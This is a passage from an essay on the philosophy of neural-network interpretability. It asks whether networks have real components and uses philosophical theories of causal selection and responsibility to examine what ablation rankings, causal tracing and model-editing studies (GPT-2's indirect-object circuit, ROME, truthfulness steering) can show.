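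- The combined subnetworks disagree with the original on at most 10% of difficult inputs, meaning the fifth of inputs on which the original is least decided.
- No two subnetworks overlap by more than half.
- Each subnetwork leaves out at least 30% of the original.

BERT-small, a language model, passed when sorting texts into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 36%. It failed when sorting news stories into four categories, with 21.3% disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed. The overlap condition was essential because one pruning method kept disagreement below 1%, but only by choosing nearly the same subnetwork for every class.

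Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be divided and vision models can't. That conclusion is too strong, because their method also failed on one of their two language tasks. Its failures show only that it found no division by class into whole neurons or channels. An image classifier might still have well-defined parts that detect fur or wheels and are used for many classes, much as the microprocessor's transistors are used for many games.

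Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, give a more general reason for doubt. Ordinary training optimizes a network's output and doesn't require each function to have its own weights. They compare the result to a motor in which every part contributes to every function, so replacing the bearings would affect the speed control. They would rather train networks to have separate parts from the start. They argue for this view but don't measure it, and VPD's result counts against its strongest form. If every weight served every function, it would be surprising for 2% of the pieces to be enough at a time. But VPD recovers the model only approximately, so a good deal of entanglement could remain in what it misses.

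### Realism and pragmatism

A *realist* about components thinks that a network has a correct division whether or not anyone has found it. A *pragmatist* thinks that a division is good if it helps people predict or change what the network does, and that several can be equally good.

The best argument for realism is that some divisions stay much the same when the researcher's choices change. If a method imposed its pieces on the network, giving it room for more pieces should make it produce more, as happens with transcoders. VPD produced about the same number across an eightfold range of available room. We would expect this if there were a fixed number of pieces to find, although a constant count doesn't prove that each run finds the same ones. Realists can also reply to Méloux and colleagues that weak tests let false explanations pass, and that the solution is better tests.

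The pragmatist's best argument is that better tests require choices that the network doesn't determine. Researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description, what counts as simple, and which texts to use. Bushnaq and colleagues sound like realists when they write of "ground truth" mechanisms, though they add in a footnote that this requires first accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also suggest a practical standard for the adversary, which should be strong enough to cover the removals that people will actually want to perform. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point with an example from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results.

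But if usefulness is all that matters, as a pragmatist holds, the emoticon experiment favours fine-tuning, which doesn't require dividing the network. A pragmatist would have to say what else the pieces are useful for. Also, explanations that fit every test so far can still lead to different predictions about a change nobody has tried, and at most one of those predictions will be right.

A moderate view fits the evidence best. The effect of subtracting a particular vector from the model's weights is a fact about the model, however we divide the rest, but whether that vector is one of the model's components depends on the behaviour in question and on what we require of a good division. This is close to Cummins's view of functions. Some divisions are still better than others. The lookup table is a bad one by almost any standard, because it fails on any new prompt.

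## What causal claims can an importance ranking support?

Once researchers have chosen how to divide a network into units, they can measure each unit's effect and rank them. They may then call the top-ranked unit the cause of the behaviour and treat those near the bottom as background. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether this kind of distinction between cause and background reflects anything in the world.

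### A cause and the cause

A forest fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a spark, but a ranger will say that lightning caused it. Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* traces the debate to John Stuart Mill, who complained of the "capricious manner" in which people pick one condition and call it the cause. David Lewis wanted to explain what makes something one of the causes, and his theory counts the oxygen as one. He called singling out *the* cause "invidious discrimination" and did not address it.

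Other philosophers found some pattern in how people choose a cause. J. L. Mackie held that people ask about causes within a *causal field*, which is the range of cases they are comparing. Someone who asks what caused an explosion wants to know how this occasion differed from those when nothing exploded. Oxygen was present on all of them, so it can't be the answer.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that people tend to call whatever is abnormal the cause, and that what counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. In their example, an Indian peasant says that a drought caused a famine, while the World Food Authority blames the government's failure to build up reserves and treats the drought as a mere condition. What we expect of people also affects what we call a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes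 flowers that die because a gardener fails to water them. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but many people count only the gardener's failure as a cause.

Wang and colleagues made a similar selection when they compared the Mary sentences with sentences that contain three different names. An MLP block that does the same thing in both kinds of sentence is like the oxygen. The model may need it to complete any sentence, but it can't explain why the model prefers "Mary" in the first kind and has no clear preference in the second.

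### Rather than what?

Schaffer thinks that we can explain most of these shifts by giving causal claims two extra places:

c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

The claim that c rather than c* caused e rather than e* is true, roughly, if e* would have happened had c* happened instead of c. Suppose a railway switch has three settings: "broken" derails the train, "local" brings it to the station slowly, and "express" brings it there quickly. Someone chooses "local". This choice caused the passengers to arrive if the alternative was "broken", but not if the alternative was "express", since they would have arrived anyway. Choosing "local" rather than "express" did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

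Philosophers disagree about whether context changes the truth of a causal claim or only whether the claim is worth making. Lewis took the second view, so he would say that oxygen did cause the fire but that this is usually irrelevant. Schaffer replies that we don't deny a truth just because it is irrelevant. If a man keeps announcing that the earth is round, we may think him mad, but we don't contradict him, whereas the rangers would flatly deny that oxygen caused the fire. Schaffer admits that this argument isn't decisive.

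Interpretability researchers can avoid the dispute by stating the contrast. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of a unit as

IE(m; x; z, z₁, z₂) = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is the measure, x is the input, z is the unit, z₁ is its normal activation and z₂ is the replacement. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the value. To say that head 9.9 is important is to fill in z and leave the reader to guess the rest. Zero ablation and mean ablation use different values of z₂, so they answer different questions and can disagree without either being wrong.

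### What makes some causes more useful than others

*Causes that Make a Difference* (Waters, 2007) argues that singling out one cause among many can be more than a matter of the investigator's interests. Many things could change the colour of a fruit fly's eyes, including the proteins in its cells. But in one classic kind of experiment, only one gene varied across the flies, and that variation accounted for all the variation in their eye colour. The gene was therefore the *actual difference maker* in that population, while the proteins were only potential difference makers. Waters concludes that genes and the rest of the cell are not on a par as causes.

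Mean ablation over the same prompts comes close to this idea, because replacing a unit's output with its mean changes nothing if that output is the same on every prompt. Zero ablation also detects potential difference makers, which are units that would affect the model's output if their own output changed.

When several factors vary at once, Waters looks for *fine-grained specificity*. A cause has this property if it can take many values and each value produces a different effect. *Causal selection in context* (2025) explains that DNA is a highly specific cause of RNA because different DNA sequences lead to many different RNA sequences. A head that copies whichever name it attends to would also be specific, because different outputs would lead to different answers, but a head that always adds the same vector would not be.

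When researchers check whether removing a circuit harms one task more than others, they are testing a different kind of specificity, closer to the notion of a cause with only one effect, which James Woodward also discusses. A name-copying head could have fine control over the answer in dozens of tasks, and so be specific in Waters's sense but not in this second sense.

Woodward also asks whether a causal relation is *stable*, meaning that it still holds when background conditions change. Head 9.9's effect is not very stable if the background is the whole rest of the model, because the effect is far larger in a corrupted run than in a clean one. It is much more stable if the background is a single S-inhibition head, since Kadu and colleagues found that changing one of those heads barely altered the effect of a given name mover output. A claim that a cause is stable should therefore list the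 background changes under which its effect held.

### Degree of responsibility

A ranking could also measure how close a unit came to making a difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets zero. Here is how it works for an election with eleven voters:

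| Result | Would changing one winning vote alter the outcome? | N | Responsibility of each winning vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 8–3 | No | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | No | 5 | 1/6 |

In the 11–0 election, removing votes one at a time would suggest that no vote had any effect, but each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. These values are not shares of a total, since they add up to almost 2. Shapley values would give each voter 1/11. Halpern's later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), adds a case in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, all for the winner. The first voter has a responsibility of 1 and the second has 1/2, because the second voter's three votes would be decisive if the first split the eight evenly.

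An ablation effect measures how much removing a unit changes the output in the network's present state, while degree of responsibility depends on the fewest other changes needed to make the unit decisive. The two can rank units in opposite orders. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and the alternative is 3, and contributions add up. If one head contributes 2 and another contributes 1.5, removing either leaves "Mary" with the higher logit, but removing both does not, so each head has a responsibility of 1/2 for that result. In a second sentence, the logit difference is 0.01 and a head contributes 0.02. Removing this head reverses the result, so its responsibility is 1, although its effect is a hundred times smaller than that of the first head.

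Degree of responsibility also treats spares differently from Shapley values. In one example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0, as long as the causal model records whose rock hit the bottle. If the model records only who threw, it doesn't distinguish between them, and each gets 1/2.

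Suzy's score also depends on which situations we are willing to consider. If we allow one in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses anyway, the outcome depends on Suzy without any further change, and her responsibility rises to 1. That situation may seem too strange to count, but path patching creates its equivalent when it swaps out a name mover and holds the backup heads at their original outputs.

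### If importance shifts with context, is it objective?

All this invites a sceptical argument:

1. A unit's importance changes with the prompts, the replacement value and the measure, and researchers choose all of these.
2. Anything that changes with researchers' choices is not an objective fact about the network.
3. Claims about components rest on importance.
4. So claims about components are not objective.

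Premise 1 is well supported. Premise 3 is doubtful, because a kidney is a component even when removing it has no effect, but importance is certainly part of the evidence that something is a component. The main mistake is in premise 2. The effect of swapping one output of head 9.9 for another depends on which outputs are swapped, the prompt and the measure. Once these are specified, the effect is a fact about GPT-2 small, and anyone who runs the experiment correctly will get the same number.

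On the Mary task, head 9.9 ranks first in the restoring experiment and head 8.6 ranks first in the corrupting one. Both rankings are correct, and nothing in the network makes either one the real order, so head 9.9 is not simply more important than head 8.6.

The sceptic's best reply is that the cause we find depends largely on the contrast we choose. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, makes this point against Waters, who had argued that choosing a population of flies only settles which effect we want to explain, and that the facts then settle the cause. Northcott replies that the choice also restricts which causes can be found. Some flies had the alternative gene but none lacked the protein, so only the gene could be the actual difference maker. In a population where every fly had the same gene but some lacked the protein, the actual difference maker would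 be the protein.

The choice of prompts has the same effect. Corrupted sentences that only swap the two names hide the induction heads, so choosing those prompts largely excludes these heads before anything is measured.

Lauren Ross's possible answer is that our aims determine what sort of cause we want, and the facts then determine which causes are of that sort. *Causal selection in context* objects that aims and facts are not so separate, because a research programme tends to adopt aims that suit the causes its methods can already find. This seems true of interpretability. Patching works best when researchers can write matched pairs of prompts with short answers, so they have studied many behaviours that can be tested this way. The same paper warns that philosophers who look for lessons in celebrated explanations are working from a biased sample, and the Mary circuit is one of the most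 celebrated circuits.

These are good reasons to distrust a ranking presented as a property of the network itself, but not to doubt the individual effects. Northcott accepts that the facts determine the ranking once the population and the effect are fixed. So researchers have to either defend their choice of contrast, for example by using prompts that resemble the text the model will process in practice, or show that the result holds under a different one.

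### Five claims that need different evidence

Papers often move from "removing this head lowers the score" to "this head does the task" without noticing that these are different claims. It helps to separate them by the evidence they need:

| Claim about a unit | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It made a difference here | One exact intervention on one prompt, with a stated replacement |
| It makes a difference across a class of inputs | Effects on a fresh sample from that class, including how much they vary |
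| It matters for this behaviour and not others | Effects on other behaviours that the model can perform, compared with those of similar units |
| It performs this role | Advance predictions of what an intervention will change and what it will leave alone |
| Changing it will control the behaviour | The change itself, tried on new inputs and compared with changes elsewhere |

A ranking based on exact interventions supports the claim that its top units made a difference on the prompts tested. If those prompts are a decent sample of a class of inputs, it also supports that claim for the class. An attribution ranking supports neither claim until somebody checks it against exact measurements. No ranking of effects on a single behaviour can show that a unit matters only for that behaviour, and a unit's relevance to a behaviour doesn't establish that it has a particular role in it. These claims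 also don't form a sequence in which each implies the one before, since a head that copies words in every task has a role without being specific to any task.

The claim about control matters most to people outside the field, and philosophers have encouraged them to expect such control. Millière and Buckner say that mechanistic explanations reveal opportunities for control, and Williams and colleagues count this among the main virtues of these explanations. If so, finding where a model stores a fact should tell us where to change it.

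### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, gets right. It located each fact with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. For example, a model asked which city the Space Needle is in gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks and measures how much of the lost probability comes back. The more comes back, the more information about the fact those outputs seem to carry.

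They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that alters one weight matrix in one MLP block to make the model give a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Tracing effects barely predicted edit success, although edits should work best in the layers with the largest effects if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

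Those last figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, leaving few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the layer edited explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is nearly the same set-up as tracing itself.

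Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough edit in one layer may override what several others have added. Finding the layers that store a fact therefore doesn't tell you which layers could be edited to override it.

On Schaffer's account, a causal claim includes a contrast for both the cause and the effect, and tracing and editing differ in both. Tracing compares a block's normal output with its output under noise to find what restores "Seattle". Editing compares the block's present weights with newly designed ones to find what replaces "Seattle" with another city. A result in one experiment therefore doesn't guarantee the corresponding result in the other. The tracing results can still be right about where the information is, but they came from short factual prompts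 in fairly small models, and other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

### Does successful control show where a behaviour is?

Researchers also edit the units they have identified and, when the behaviour changes as expected, take this as confirmation that they found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a well-known case. Earlier researchers had found the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a suitable vector to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful.

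Wang and Veitch first repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The original heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), but the test may have favoured them because the vectors came from the same activations used to select the heads. They therefore used training to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five matched the fine-tuned model, and none of those five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

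Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. This seems right for edits optimised by training, which may add a new mechanism instead of using an existing one. However, their edits were not fully local. Each one acted only through the chosen heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The original 16 heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have had some role in truthfulness.

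Understanding what components do can still help with control. Merullo and colleagues used what they knew about the Mary circuit to choose which heads to adjust on the coloured objects task, and accuracy rose sharply. Their hypothesis about what the heads do was a much better guide to how to change them than a high rank would have been. But the evidence for control was the improved accuracy, not the hypothesis.

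### Rewriting an overclaimed sentence

Consider a sentence of a kind that is common in summaries of circuits:

> Head 9.9 is the most important head for identifying the indirect object.

It leaves out the contrast, the inputs and the intervention, and describes the behaviour in a way that suggests a role. Using the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one could write instead:

We ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences, each with three different names, and replaced head 9.9's output with its output on the matching Mary sentence. This raised the logit of the right name relative to the wrong one by 2.575 on average, more than the same replacement did at any other head.

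Here, "most important" means that head 9.9 produced the largest average rise in logit difference in one kind of experiment, and "identifying the indirect object" means preferring one of two names. This narrower wording fits the evidence, which suggests that other heads work out which name to choose and head 9.9 copies it. The reverse replacement, in the Mary sentence, lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, and replacing any of eleven other heads lowers it more.
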